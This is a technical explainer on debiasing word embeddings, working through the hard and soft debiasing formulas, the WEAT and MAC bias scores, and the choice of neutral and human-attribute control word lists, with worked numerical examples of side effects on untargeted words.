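# How debiasing word embeddings changes neutral and human-attribute words

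## Word vectors, cosine similarity and the debiasing procedure

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, a fixed list of numbers, often 300 of them. A program calculates these numbers from a large body of text by tracking which words occur near which others. Words that occur near similar words get similar vectors, so "cat" ends up nearer to "dog" than to "regulation". Web search, sentiment analysis and many other language systems have used these vectors as input because computers can compare lists of numbers far more easily than meanings.

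The same training picks up stereotypes. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied vectors that the program word2vec had learned from Google News articles. Adding and subtracting these vectors solves simple analogies, so "man is to king as woman is to" yields "queen". The same method completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Debiasing methods edit the vectors to weaken links of this kind. The edits also affect words well beyond these stereotypes, moving "clock" and "dinner" along with "nurse". Researchers disagree about which of these changes are damage and which are intended.

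Most current language models compute a new vector for a word in each sentence instead of looking up a fixed one. Fixed vectors are still used where computing power or text is scarce. *StaRSE* (2026), a compact encoder for Russian sentences, uses them, and *Corpora deduplication or duplication in Natural Language Processing of few resourced languages?* (2026) describes them as still competitive for Nahuatl, a Mexican language with few digital resources. Social scientists also use them to measure meaning, a use that Plisiecki defends in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026).

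### Cosine similarity and cosine distance

The usual way to compare two word vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot in the numerator means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the products. The bars stand for the length of a vector. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine.

If u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the products of their coordinates are 12 and 12, which add up to 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04, which means the two arrows point almost the same way. If v is (−4, 3) instead, the products cancel and the arrows are at right angles, so the similarity is 0 and the distance is 1, the value for unrelated words. An arrow pointing the opposite way from u, (−3, −4), gives a similarity of −1 and a distance of 2. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so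 Bolukbasi and colleagues rescale every vector to length 1 at the start, after which the cosine is just u · v.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, note that cosine distance is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, because the path between two vectors can be shorter through a third vector than directly. For example, with vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a cosine distance of 0.29, so the two steps together are shorter than the direct distance of 1.

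### Finding the bias subspace

Removing gender from a word's vector requires first finding a direction that represents gender. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a candidate. Different gendered pairs give different directions, partly because the words in a pair differ in more than gender. For example, "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" can mean exempting someone from a new rule. Any finite body of text also adds noise.

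Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore pool ten pairs, including she/he, woman/man, daughter/son and Mary/John. Each pair is a defining set, whose words mean much the same apart from the group they refer to. The procedure has three steps.

1. For each defining set D_i, compute the mean vector μ_i of its words.
2. Subtract that mean from each word in the set. What the words share drops out, and what separates them stays.
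3. Run principal component analysis on all the leftovers together. This standard technique finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most, in order of importance.

The first k directions, b_1 to b_k, form the bias subspace B. One direction was enough for gender, because the top component explained far more of the variance than any other. For ten random vectors, by contrast, the share explained by each successive component fell gradually.

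Crowd workers in the United States supplied 100 words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and 100 that carry a gender stereotype, such as "sewing". A simple classifier that only checked whether a word lay closer to "she" or to "he" sorted 92% of the first list correctly and 89% of the second. This is good evidence that the she–he direction captures what people mean by gender. But the direction cannot by itself separate gender that is part of a word's definition from stereotype, so someone has to list the words that may keep their gender.

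### Hard debiasing: neutralize and equalize

Bolukbasi and colleagues identified gender-specific words and treated all others as neutral. Using dictionary definitions, they picked 218 gender-specific words from a working vocabulary of 26,377. They then trained a classifier on those choices and applied it to the rest of the full vocabulary of three million entries, which brought the gender-specific total to 6,449. The procedure therefore edits more than 99% of the vocabulary. They acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and should ideally depend on the application.

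Neutralizing removes the bias component from each neutral word. The component of a word w inside the subspace is

w_B = (w · b_1) b_1 + … + (w · b_k) b_k

and the new vector is

w' = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

The subtraction wipes out the gender part. The division stretches what remains back to length 1.

Equalizing deals with the protected words, those that name or mark a group. It takes equality sets such as {grandmother, grandfather} and makes the members identical in everything except the bias component, which it makes symmetric. For a set E with mean μ, let μ_B be the part of the mean inside the subspace and let ν = μ − μ_B be the part outside it. Each word w in E then becomes

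w' = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖

In a toy example with two dimensions, the horizontal axis is the gender direction, with female to the right. The vectors for "she" (0.8, 0.6), "he" (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" (0.6, 0.8) all have length 1. Before debiasing, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "she" and 0.28 with "he".

Neutralizing removes the horizontal part of "nurse", leaving (0, 0.8), and rescales it to (0, 1). Its similarity is now 0.6 with "she" and 0.8 with "he". The stereotype has flipped because "she" and "he" also differ in the vertical direction, so the method needs equalizing as well. The mean of the pair is (0.1, 0.7), so ν is (0, 0.7), and the square root is 0.71. "She" becomes (0.71, 0.7) and "he" becomes (−0.71, 0.7). "Nurse" now has a similarity of 0.7 with both.

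(Two dimensions exaggerate the violence of the edit. With one dimension gone, every neutral word has to point straight up or straight down. A real embedding of 300 numbers has 299 directions left.)

The tie between "she" and "he" would occur whatever numbers were chosen. After equalizing, the words in any equality set differ only inside the subspace. Every neutralized word has no component there, so it is equally similar to all the words in the set. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "babysit", which ends up exactly as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother", but can still be closer to both of them than to "guy" and "gal".

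Subtracting μ_B matters because "male" and "female" both fall on the female side of the gender direction in the Google News vectors, with "female" further out. Without this centring, rescaling would give the two words the same vector.

Bolukbasi and colleagues note that equalizing can remove useful distinctions between words. A language system should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", but equalizing makes "grandfather" and "grandmother" differ only in gender, so that distinction is lost.

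WEFE, a library of bias tests and debiasing methods for word embeddings, applies multiclass hard debiasing to every word by default, so users can easily overlook how many words the method affects. Users can supply a list of target words or a list of words to ignore, but according to the documentation, equalizing may still alter words on the ignore list.

### Soft debiasing

Hard debiasing is all or nothing for each word. Soft debiasing looks for a compromise, in the form of a single matrix T that multiplies every vector in the vocabulary. Write W for the matrix of all word vectors and N for the matrix of the neutral ones. T is the matrix that minimizes

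‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

where the double bars mean "square every entry of the matrix and add them up". The entries of WᵀW are the similarities between all pairs of words, so the first term charges a cost for every similarity that T disturbs. The second term charges a cost for whatever overlap with the bias subspace the neutral words retain. As a last step the method rescales all vectors to length 1.

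A larger λ gives more weight to removing bias relative to preserving similarities, and at λ = 0 the best choice is to change nothing. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2 in their experiments. They compare using a very large λ to hard debiasing, but the comparison holds only for the neutral words. The same matrix T transforms the whole vocabulary, so if it erased the gender direction from thousands of neutral words, it would also erase it from "she" and "he", where hard debiasing keeps it.

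Hard debiasing therefore directly changes the vectors of the words on its lists, whereas soft debiasing slightly changes the entire space. With either method, the similarity between two words can change even when neither is a target of the debiasing.

### Three or more groups

Bolukbasi and colleagues treat gender as having two poles, an approach that does not suit religion or race. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to both with a small change, allowing defining sets to hold more than two words. For religion, it uses five sets of three words, with one word for each faith in every set. One set holds the names of the religions (judaism, christianity, islam), and the others hold words for their followers, houses of worship (such as "mosque"), scriptures (such as "torah") and clergy (such as "priest").

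As before, the procedure subtracts each set's mean from its members, runs principal component analysis on all the resulting differences, and keeps the first k components as the religion subspace. The same five sets serve as equality sets, and both the hard and the soft method apply, with λ again set to 0.2.

A word's position along a gender direction is easy to interpret because the direction has a female end and a male end. A religion subspace has no such ends, and Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure the size of a word's bias component but not the extremes of each class.

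The choice of k also matters more for religion than for gender. With one dimension, the equalizing formula allows only two positions, one on each side of ν, so at least two of "judaism", "christianity" and "islam" would get the same vector. With two dimensions, all three can have different vectors. Manzini and colleagues suggest choosing k based on how much of the variance each component explains, and their appendix tries one, two and three dimensions for religion.

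Manzini and colleagues trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences from a Reddit corpus that sorts posts by the author's country. They used only posts from the United States, where most of the stereotype research they relied on was done. From that research they compiled attribute words, the words whose link to a group is being tested. The religion list has eleven: "greedy", "cheap", "hairy" and "liberal" for Jews; "judgemental", "conservative" and "familial" for Christians; and "violent", "terrorist", "dirty" and "uneducated" for Muslims. The researchers caution that lists built on American data may not apply to other cultures.

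### Two scores for bias: WEAT and MAC

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that infers associations from how fast people pair concepts. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

It needs two groups of protected words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For any protected word t, compute how much closer it lies to A than to B:

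s(t) = mean similarity of t to the words in A − mean similarity of t to the words in B

The score compares the two groups on this measure:

WEAT = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A score of 0 means that the two groups relate to the attributes in the same way. With groups of equal size, the score cannot exceed 2. To judge whether a result could be due to chance, Caliskan and colleagues reshuffle the words of X and Y into new halves and count how often a random split produces a larger difference.

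Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak give a small example in which X is "he" and "man", Y is "she" and "woman", A is "boss" and "architect", and B is "nurse" and "receptionist". "He" has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 with the words in A and of 0.2 and 0.1 with the words in B, so s(he) = 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. The other three values are 0.3 for "man", −0.3 for "she" and −0.6 for "woman". The group means are 0.4 and −0.45, a difference of 0.85. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.44, so WEAT is about 1.92, close to its maximum.

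WEAT handles two groups at a time. For three or more, Manzini and colleagues proposed MAC. It takes a set T of protected words and several attribute sets A_1, A_2 and so on, one for each stereotype. For each protected word and each attribute set, compute the average cosine distance:

S(t, A_j) = mean of (1 − cos(t, a)) over all words a in A_j

MAC is the mean of S over all protected words and all attribute sets. A rise towards 1 is interpreted as less bias. For religion, MAC on the Reddit vectors was 0.859 before debiasing, 0.934 after hard debiasing and 0.894 after soft debiasing.

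Manzini and colleagues call the score "mean average cosine similarity", but their formula averages cosine distances, which they write as "cos". The score of 0.934 therefore means that mosques and terrorism are nearly unrelated, though a reader who trusts the name would think they had become nearly synonymous. Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'*, use the same name for a formula that also computes distances. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak use the accurate name, mean average cosine distance.

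A more serious weakness is that MAC averages the distances between every protected word and every stereotype, whichever group the stereotype belongs to. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's distances for "muslim" include 0.52 to "uneducated" (from the Muslim stereotype), 0.45 to "conservative" (Christian) and 0.88 to "hairy" (Jewish). A MAC built from these three alone would be 0.62, and a reader could not tell from it that the closest word belongs to another religion's stereotype.

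The full religion data has 165 pairs, formed from fifteen protected words and eleven attributes. Only 55 of them join a word to the stereotype of its own religion. The other 110, such as "quran" and "greedy", match no stereotype on the list. Debiasing can therefore raise the MAC score by pushing "quran" away from "greedy" while "muslim" stays just as close to "terrorist". WEAT is less affected because it subtracts one set of similarities from another, which cancels any shift common to all of them. MAC counts such a shift in full as progress.

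## Which words count as neutral or human, and when a change is a side effect

To call a shift damage instead of progress, a researcher needs a view about which words should not have moved. The usual answer is neutral words, but "neutral" has at least three senses in this literature, and a word that is neutral in one sense may not be in another.

### Three senses of "neutral"

Bolukbasi and colleagues call a word neutral if its definition does not tie it to one gender. "Shoes" and "flight attendant" are neutral, while "brother" and "businesswoman" are not. By this test, "nurse" is neutral even though its vector leans heavily towards "she", and debiasing should remove that lean.

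To separate gender-specific words from neutral ones, they searched WordNet, a dictionary database, for words whose definitions mention "female", "man", "daughter" or similar terms, then reviewed the results by hand. They dropped "mating", which involves both sexes, and all clothing, reasoning that people of every gender wear any given garment. With web search in mind, they counted doubtful words as neutral. The remaining 218 words became the gender-specific list, and all other words were neutral by default.

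They admit that some choices were hard. People mostly associate "rabbi" and "beard" with men, but Reform Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis and some women have beards. "Nursing" is neutral as a profession but not when it means breastfeeding, and both senses share one vector. The final list includes "beard" but leaves out "rabbi" and "nursing". It also includes "deer" and "lion", presumably because their dictionary definitions mention the male's antlers or mane.

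"Maid" is on the list too, so it keeps its gender, but Manzini and colleagues put it among their stereotypes of women, next to "nurse" and "librarian". The link between "maid" and "she" therefore counts as part of the word's definition in one study and as a bias in the other.

The extension to three million words added errors. In cross-validation the classifier was right on well over 99% of words, but labeling every word neutral would be about as accurate, because almost all of them are. The F-score, which measures how well the classifier finds the rare gender-specific words, was only 0.63 out of 1. The extended list of 6,449 words therefore probably includes some neutral words, which keep their gender lean, and hard debiasing probably removes gender from some words that have it by definition.

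MAC relies on a different sense of the word. Its attribute words are those that Manzini and colleagues think "should not be associated with" any of the group words. This standard is stricter than that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who want "nurse" to be equally close to "woman" and "man". They point out that closeness to "woman" is not necessarily biased, because "nurse" is also somewhat close to "man" and all three words refer to humans. Under MAC, the ideal is no similarity to any group word. That ideal is doubtful for some words on the religion list, such as "conservative". Conservative Judaism is a denomination, so text about synagogues will use the word without any stereotype.

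In the third sense, neutral words are those that nobody expects to be linked to any group, so nobody sees a need to debias them. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak use this sense for their control list, which contains words they "intuitively considered neutral". Bolukbasi and colleagues would call both "clock" and "nurse" neutral, but only "clock" would qualify for a control list.

### Why human-attribute words need a list of their own

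A control list is useful because unrelated words do not reliably have a similarity of 0. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, drew 100,000 random pairs of words from the Google News vectors and found an average similarity of 0.13 (standard deviation 0.11), which is an average distance of 0.87. The MAC score for religion that Manzini and colleagues set out to correct was similar, at 0.859. The two figures come from different embeddings, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a score below 1 is weak evidence of bias on its own.

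Random words are still a poor comparison for "greedy" or "nurse", which describe people, as "jew" and "she" do. "Nurse" may be closer to "she" than "clock" is simply because "nurse" and "she" both refer to people. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak therefore added a second control list of 85 ordinary words about people and their activities, such as "walk" and "dinner". People in texts eat, walk and visit each other, so "dinner" may well be closer to "aunt" than "hydroxide" is, without any stereotype. If "nurse" is closer to "she" than these human-related words are too, the fact that both refer to people is a much weaker explanation. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that anyone who insists on a single number for bias should use the gap between stereotype words and human-attribute words, together with its uncertainty.

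### What the control lists contain

The same two lists are used for religion, gender and race. The neutral list has more than 220 words. Many of its words are good choices, such as "clock", "garlic" and "transistors". Others look randomly drawn from Reddit, including "smurfing", "winamp" and the misspelling "literaly".

Several words are not neutral for at least one of the three group distinctions:

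- "Eid" is a Muslim festival, "epistles" usually means letters in the New Testament, and "parable" is a word that readers of the Bible know well. For religion, "eid" is comparable to "queen" for gender: its link to one group is part of its meaning.
- "Billy", "donovan" and "allie" are first names, like the pair Mary and John that helps define the gender direction.
- "Forceful" is a male trait in the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1970s about traits that society considers desirable in men and in women, which Zhang and colleagues used as a source of stereotypes. "Helpful" is one of the examples that Bolukbasi and colleagues give of benevolent sexism, the attribution of pleasant qualities to women in ways that can still hold them back.
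- "Exports" is harmless for gender, but the protected words for race include "china" and "america", and news about countries is full of trade.

A few bad entries hardly affect a list's average. If "eid" had a similarity of 0.6 with "muslim" and a sound control word had 0.1, using "eid" instead of the control word would raise the list's mean by about 0.002. Bad entries matter more when someone uses a single word as an example.

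A bigger problem is that each list contains words that seem to belong on the other. The human-attribute list contains "storage", "window", "door", "plane" and "annually", while the neutral list contains "nodded", "sip", "headache" and "backpacking", which are things people do or suffer. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak give "eat", "walk" and "sleep" as examples of neutral words, whose similarity to protected words should average around 0. They then put all three on the human-attribute list, which is separate because its words may be closer to protected words. This mixing makes the two lists more alike, so a small difference between their averages is weak evidence about whether words about people really behave differently.

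Poor word lists are common. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 lists from 18 influential papers on measuring bias and found that seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so any test that used it to measure whether female words are closer to domestic work would partly compare female words with each other. They also took six published lists of female words and measured how close each was to unpleasant words in two sets of vectors, one from reviews of romance novels and one from reviews of history and biography. The results were similar across the six lists for romance but varied widely for history and biography. A researcher asking which genre portrays women more negatively could therefore get a different answer by choosing a different list.

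Their study dealt with words for groups and concepts, but part of speech and frequency can affect the bias scores of control words too. The gender stereotypes in the data of Manzini and colleagues are all occupations, so they are all nouns, while the human-attribute list contains many verbs. Some of the difference between the two sets could therefore be grammatical. A second control list, matched for frequency and part of speech, would show how much the choice of the first list matters.

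### Intended changes and side effects

A side effect is a change that debiasing was not meant to cause, so identifying one requires knowing the aim. Bolukbasi and colleagues have two aims. The first is to reduce bias, so that neutral words are equally close to "she" and "he" and gender no longer links neutral words to one another. The second is to keep the vectors useful by preserving links between neutral words that have nothing to do with gender, even within stereotyped fields such as fashion or football, as well as definitional links, such as the one between "man" and "father".

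Debiasing aims to remove the gender component from all neutral words, and its designers count "clock" as neutral, so they can defend moving it. If "clock" was slightly closer to "he" than to "she" before and is equally close to both afterwards, the method has worked.

However, this reply applies to only part of the movement. In the two-dimensional example, debiasing made "nurse" equally similar to "she" and "he", which was a goal. But it also raised the average of the two similarities from 0.62 to 0.7, which none of the goals requires.

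Changes between two neutral words are harder to classify. In the Google News vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" lean female. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias and want to reduce it. They measure it by removing the gender direction from both words, rescaling them, and calculating the share of their original similarity that is lost. The share is 67% for "softball" and "receptionist" but −1% for "softball" and "pitcher", so the second similarity does not come from gender.

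These two results are sensible, but the measure cannot identify side effects. It calculates the "gender share" of a similarity by removing the gender direction and rescaling, which is what hard debiasing does to neutral words, so the share is just the proportion that hard debiasing will remove. By this measure, every loss of similarity between two neutral words would count as gender bias rather than a mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for indirect bias. Only evidence from outside the vectors, such as human judgements of which words belong together, can show whether the method removed too much.

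The same change can therefore count differently depending on who is judging it:

| Change after debiasing | Goals of Bolukbasi and colleagues | Control-word test of Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak |
|---|---|---|
| "Clock" becomes equally close to "she" and "he" | Intended | Side effect |
| "Clock" moves away from "she" and "he" alike | Not a goal | Side effect |
| "Receptionist" moves away from "softball" | Intended | Not measured |
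| "Pitcher" moves away from "softball" | Side effect | Not measured |

*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) measures what fraction of a word's nearest neighbours stay the same after debiasing, and treats any drop as distortion. If "softball" lost "receptionist" as a neighbour, the method's score would fall as much as it would for losing "pitcher".

Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, similarly sort Japanese nouns into five news categories before and after debiasing, and treat the category from before debiasing as correct. But they also argue that what counts as bias depends on the person and the situation, so their tool lets users choose how much of the gender component to remove from each category of words, from none to all of it.

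### Does a moved control word show harm?

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak describe the changes to neutral and human-attribute words as a side effect, and they call the desirability of the usual debiasing methods' results debatable. Going further and concluding that debiasing did harm would take four premises:

1. The control word had no real link to the group.
2. Its similarity to the group words before debiasing was meaningful.
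3. The similarity changed by more than it would have after the removal of an arbitrary direction.
4. Some use of the vectors depends on the old similarity.

**No real link.** "Eid" and "forceful" fail this test, while "clock" and "garlic" pass it easily. If "clock" has no component along the gender direction, neutralizing leaves its vector unchanged, so its similarity to "she" can change only if equalizing moved "she". If neutralizing does move "clock", its vector had a component along that direction. We can't tell from the movement alone whether the training text gave "clock" a spurious gender, in which case removing the component is an improvement, or the "gender" direction also carries some other meaning, in which case removing it is a loss.

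Differences in similarity of a few hundredths are small next to the spread of 0.11 that Zhang and colleagues found among random pairs. They also found that "surgeon" leans male and "surgeons" female along the she–he direction, a difference that can hardly reflect anything about surgeons. Only about a quarter of 320 occupations leaned the same way for all ten gender pairs. They also attribute the similarity of 0.50 between "computer programmer" and "homemaker" to noise, which is less convincing because 0.50 is more than three standard deviations above the average for random pairs and both words describe how a person spends the working day.

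This premise is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that neutral words have no real link to the group. If "clock" has nothing to do with Muslims, its old similarity to "muslim" had little meaning to lose. The difficulty is much smaller for human-attribute words. "Dinner" has more to do with aunts than "hydroxide" does, and that difference is not a stereotype. A change that moved "dinner" as far from "aunt" as "hydroxide" is would lose real information. Changes to human-attribute words are therefore better evidence of harm than changes to neutral words, provided that the list contains words like "dinner" and not words like "storage".

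Removing any direction from a set of vectors changes their similarities, though typically only slightly in 300 dimensions. A fair test would therefore compare removing the gender direction with removing random ones. Kresin and colleagues did part of this comparison. They ran principal component analysis on the differences between gendered words and removed the resulting components one at a time. Removing the first component, which represents gender most clearly, moved the vectors most, but removing later ones also moved them noticeably. Those later components still come from gendered pairs, so they are not arbitrary directions. Even a change larger than the random baseline would suggest harm only for words that should have had no gender lean, because successful debiasing would also produce such a change in words that did lean towards one gender.

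Whether a change matters depends on how the embeddings are used. A small change in the distance between "clock" and "she" may never affect a system that sorts news articles. Manzini and colleagues saw small gains and losses on three standard language tasks and describe many of them as of doubtful statistical significance. Bolukbasi and colleagues concede that gender associations might be useful statistics in specific applications, but they recommend erring on the side of neutrality because of the risk of amplifying stereotypes. Changes in similarity matter more to researchers who study the similarities themselves. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak note that vectors without any debiasing can be useful for tracing stereotypes through history, and for that purpose even the intended changes remove useful information.

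## How debiasing changes the similarities of words it does not target

When hard debiasing neutralizes two words, their new similarity depends only on their old similarity and each word's position along the bias direction. Much the same calculation applies to words the method does not target. The calculation also gives a rough idea of how large a change to expect, which helps in judging whether a shift in a control word is a sign of harm.

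### Neutralizing both words

Let u and v be word vectors of length 1 with similarity c, and let g be the bias direction, also of length 1. Write a = u · g and b = v · g for the components of the two words along g. For gender, a positive component is a lean towards "she" and a negative one a lean towards "he". Each vector is the sum of a part along g and a part at right angles to it:

u = a g + u⊥ and v = b g + v⊥

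Parts at right angles to each other add nothing to a dot product, so c = ab + u⊥ · v⊥. Neutralizing deletes the parts along g, which leaves a dot product of c − ab. By Pythagoras, the vectors that remain have lengths √(1 − a²) and √(1 − b²), and rescaling divides by both:

c' = (c − ab) / (√(1 − a²) √(1 − b²))

Here are four invented pairs of words, all with an original similarity of 0.2:

| Component a | Component b | New similarity c' | Change |
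|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.121 | −0.079 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.319 | +0.119 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.198 | −0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.210 | +0.010 |

Debiasing makes two words less similar if they lean the same way and more similar if they lean opposite ways. The increase is larger than the decrease because of the rescaling. Subtracting ab changes the similarity by 0.09 in both cases, lowering it to 0.11 in the first and raising it to 0.29 in the second. Dividing by 0.91 then increases both results, which offsets some of the loss in the first case and adds to the gain in the second.

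In the last row, the similarity changes only because of rescaling. The second word has no gender component, so ab is 0 and neutralizing doesn't change its vector. Its similarity to the first word still rises, because the first vector loses its gender component and rescaling enlarges what remains. Skipping the rescaling step wouldn't prevent this, since cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths.

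### What β measures

The measure of indirect bias that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed, β, is this change as a share of the original similarity:

β = (c − c') / c

For the four invented pairs, β is 40%, −59%, 1% and −5%. The 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" means that neutralizing cuts their similarity to a third of its original value. "Waitress" and "homemaker" lose 35% and 38% of their similarity to "softball". "Maestro" and "businessman" lose 42% and 31% of their similarity to "football", while "footballer" loses only 2%.

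β can be high even when the similarity changes little. If two words have a similarity of 0.02 and components of 0.1, debiasing lowers their similarity to 0.010, so β is about 50% although the similarity fell by only 0.01. If "receptionist" and "softball" had equal components, a β of 67% would require components of about 0.38 for an original similarity of 0.2, or 0.26 for an original similarity of 0.1. We cannot distinguish these cases from β alone. β is especially unhelpful for control words because their similarities to group words are often close to 0, where β becomes huge or undefined. The difference c' − c is a better measure for them.

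Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked occupations by how much closer they are to "softball" than to "football", before and after hard debiasing. "Infielder" and "major leaguer" rose into the top five on the softball side, which they count as a promising sign. But "investigator" also rose into the top five, and on the football side "cleric" took second place from "businessman", though neither word has an obvious connection with its sport. Removing gendered occupations from a ranking lets others move up, some of them because of weak and perhaps accidental similarities.

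### A random direction as a yardstick

The baseline for judging these changes is the effect of removing an arbitrary direction. For two fixed vectors and a direction picked at random in d dimensions, the change c' − c averages zero, and its standard deviation is close to

(1 − c²) / d

With c = 0.2 and d = 300, that is about 0.003. The figure is small because a vector of length 1 in 300 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√300, or 0.058, along a random direction, and the product of two such components is about 0.003.

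The similarity of the pair with components of 0.3 changed about 25 times as much as removing a random direction would typically change it. The similarity of the pair with components of 0.05 changed less than removing a random direction typically would.

Most real words are more like the second pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged the size of the gender component, ignoring its sign, over 327 occupations and got 0.08. They take this to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component. A random direction would give an average of 0.046, so 0.08 is moderately above chance. If two occupations had a similarity of 0.2 and gender components of 0.08 with the same sign, debiasing would lower their similarity to 0.195.

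Ordinary words lean even less toward either gender. Zhang and colleagues took 48,088 frequent words from the Google News vectors and calculated, for each of ten gendered pairs, how much closer each word is to the female member than to the male one. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.053 across all words and pairs. Dividing a score by the length of the difference between the two gendered vectors gives the word's component along that difference. If the two members of a pair have a similarity of 0.6, that length is 0.89 and the typical component is 0.06, almost exactly what a random direction would give. Neutralizing two ordinary words for gender should therefore change their similarity to each other by only a few thousandths, and a much larger shift in a control word needs another explanation.

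The yardstick grows roughly as the square root of the number of directions removed, from 0.0045 for two directions to 0.01 for ten. WEFE's multiclass hard debiasing removes ten by default. With five religion sets of three words, there are only ten directions to remove, because subtracting the mean from a set of three leaves two independent differences. The default therefore removes every direction in which the defining words in a set differ from one another, including differences that have nothing to do with religion. The code of Manzini and colleagues removes one direction by default.

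After debiasing, words with similar original biases still cluster together. Manzini and colleagues found that removing a larger bias subspace weakens the link between a word's original bias and the bias of its neighbours. Removing more directions therefore hides more of the bias, but it also disturbs more unrelated words.

### Words that move without being edited

Hard debiasing also moves the protected words by equalizing them, so a word can become closer to "she" or further from "he" even if its own vector does not change.

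Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "he" and "she" have a similarity of 0.6 and components of −0.3 and +0.3 on the gender direction, so their average has no gender component. The part of the average outside the gender direction, ν, then has a squared length of 0.8, and equalizing changes the two words' gender components to −√0.2 and +√0.2, or about ±0.447. Along the gender direction, an unedited word with a component of 0.1 was closer to "she" than to "he" by 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06 before equalizing. Afterward, the gap is 2 × 0.447 × 0.1 = 0.089. Equalizing is meant to make the pair symmetric, but here it also increases the gender lean of a word it does not target by about half.

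The extra gap comes from differences between "he" and "she" outside the gender direction. The squared distance between the two vectors is 0.8, of which only 0.36 lies along that direction. Equalizing removes the other 0.44 and stretches the gender part until the vectors have length 1 again. In this example, the similarity between "he" and "she" is still 0.6 afterwards, but the vectors now differ only along the gender direction.

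The unedited word's total gap can shrink or grow, because equalizing removes the part of the gap that lay outside the gender direction. The total falls from 0.11 to 0.089 if that part was 0.05 in favour of "she", and rises from 0.01 to 0.089 if it was 0.05 in favour of "he".

The change in similarity between two words therefore depends on which edit, if any, each word received. In the table below, m is the first word's average similarity to the two members of an equality set before debiasing, p is the average component of those two members along the bias direction, and s = √(1 − ‖ν‖²), which was 0.447 in the example.

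| First word | Second word | New similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralized | Neutralized | (c − ab) / (√(1 − a²) √(1 − b²)) |
| Neutralized | Unedited | (c − ab) / √(1 − a²) |
| Neutralized | Equalized | (m − ap) / √(1 − a²) |
| Unedited | Equalized | m − ap + as for one member, m − ap − as for the other |
| Unedited | Unedited | c |

The third row accounts for the result for "nurse" in the earlier two-dimensional example, where m was 0.62, p was 0.1 and a was 0.6. These values give 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7.

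Neutralizing and equalizing together replace a word's similarities to the members of a set with something close to their average. Suppose "greedy" has a similarity of 0.3 to "jew" and 0.1 to both "christian" and "muslim". If p is 0 and "greedy" has only a small religion component, all three similarities become about 0.17. This weakens the stereotypical association of "greedy" with "jew" but strengthens its association with "christian" and "muslim".

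Schlender and Spanakis found this pattern when they applied hard debiasing for religion to word2vec vectors. The average distances to the stereotype words improved for Judaism and got slightly worse for Christianity and Islam. They suspect that removing the religion subspace so harshly may introduce new bias. Averaging alone would produce the pattern if Judaism started out closest to the stereotypes.

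It would also explain why hard debiasing achieved the best WEAT scores of the three methods they compared but made MAC worse on the ConceptNet vectors. Averaging removes the differences between groups that WEAT measures. It leaves the overall distance that MAC measures roughly unchanged, and the rescaling slightly increases positive similarities.

This makes the rise in MAC that Manzini and colleagues report for religion, from 0.859 to 0.934, harder to interpret. The rise means that average similarity fell by 0.075, from 0.141 to 0.066. In the third row of the table, only the term ap can lower an average similarity, so it would have to average at least 0.075. (With more than one direction, the same reasoning applies to the sum of such terms.) If the code follows the published formulas, the religious words must therefore, on average, point the same way as the stereotype words within the removed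 subspace. That subspace is supposed to hold what separates Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but much of the measured improvement seems to come from removing something that the words for all three religions share.

### Meanings lost by averaging

Bolukbasi and colleagues give "to grandfather a regulation" as an example of a useful distinction that equalizing destroys, and it is a case of this averaging. Suppose that "regulation" has a similarity of 0.25 to "grandfather", because of the verb, and of 0.05 to "grandmother". If "regulation" has no gender component, equalizing changes both similarities to 0.15. "Grandfather" loses half of its extra closeness to legal vocabulary, and "grandmother" moves closer to that vocabulary even though it has no legal sense.

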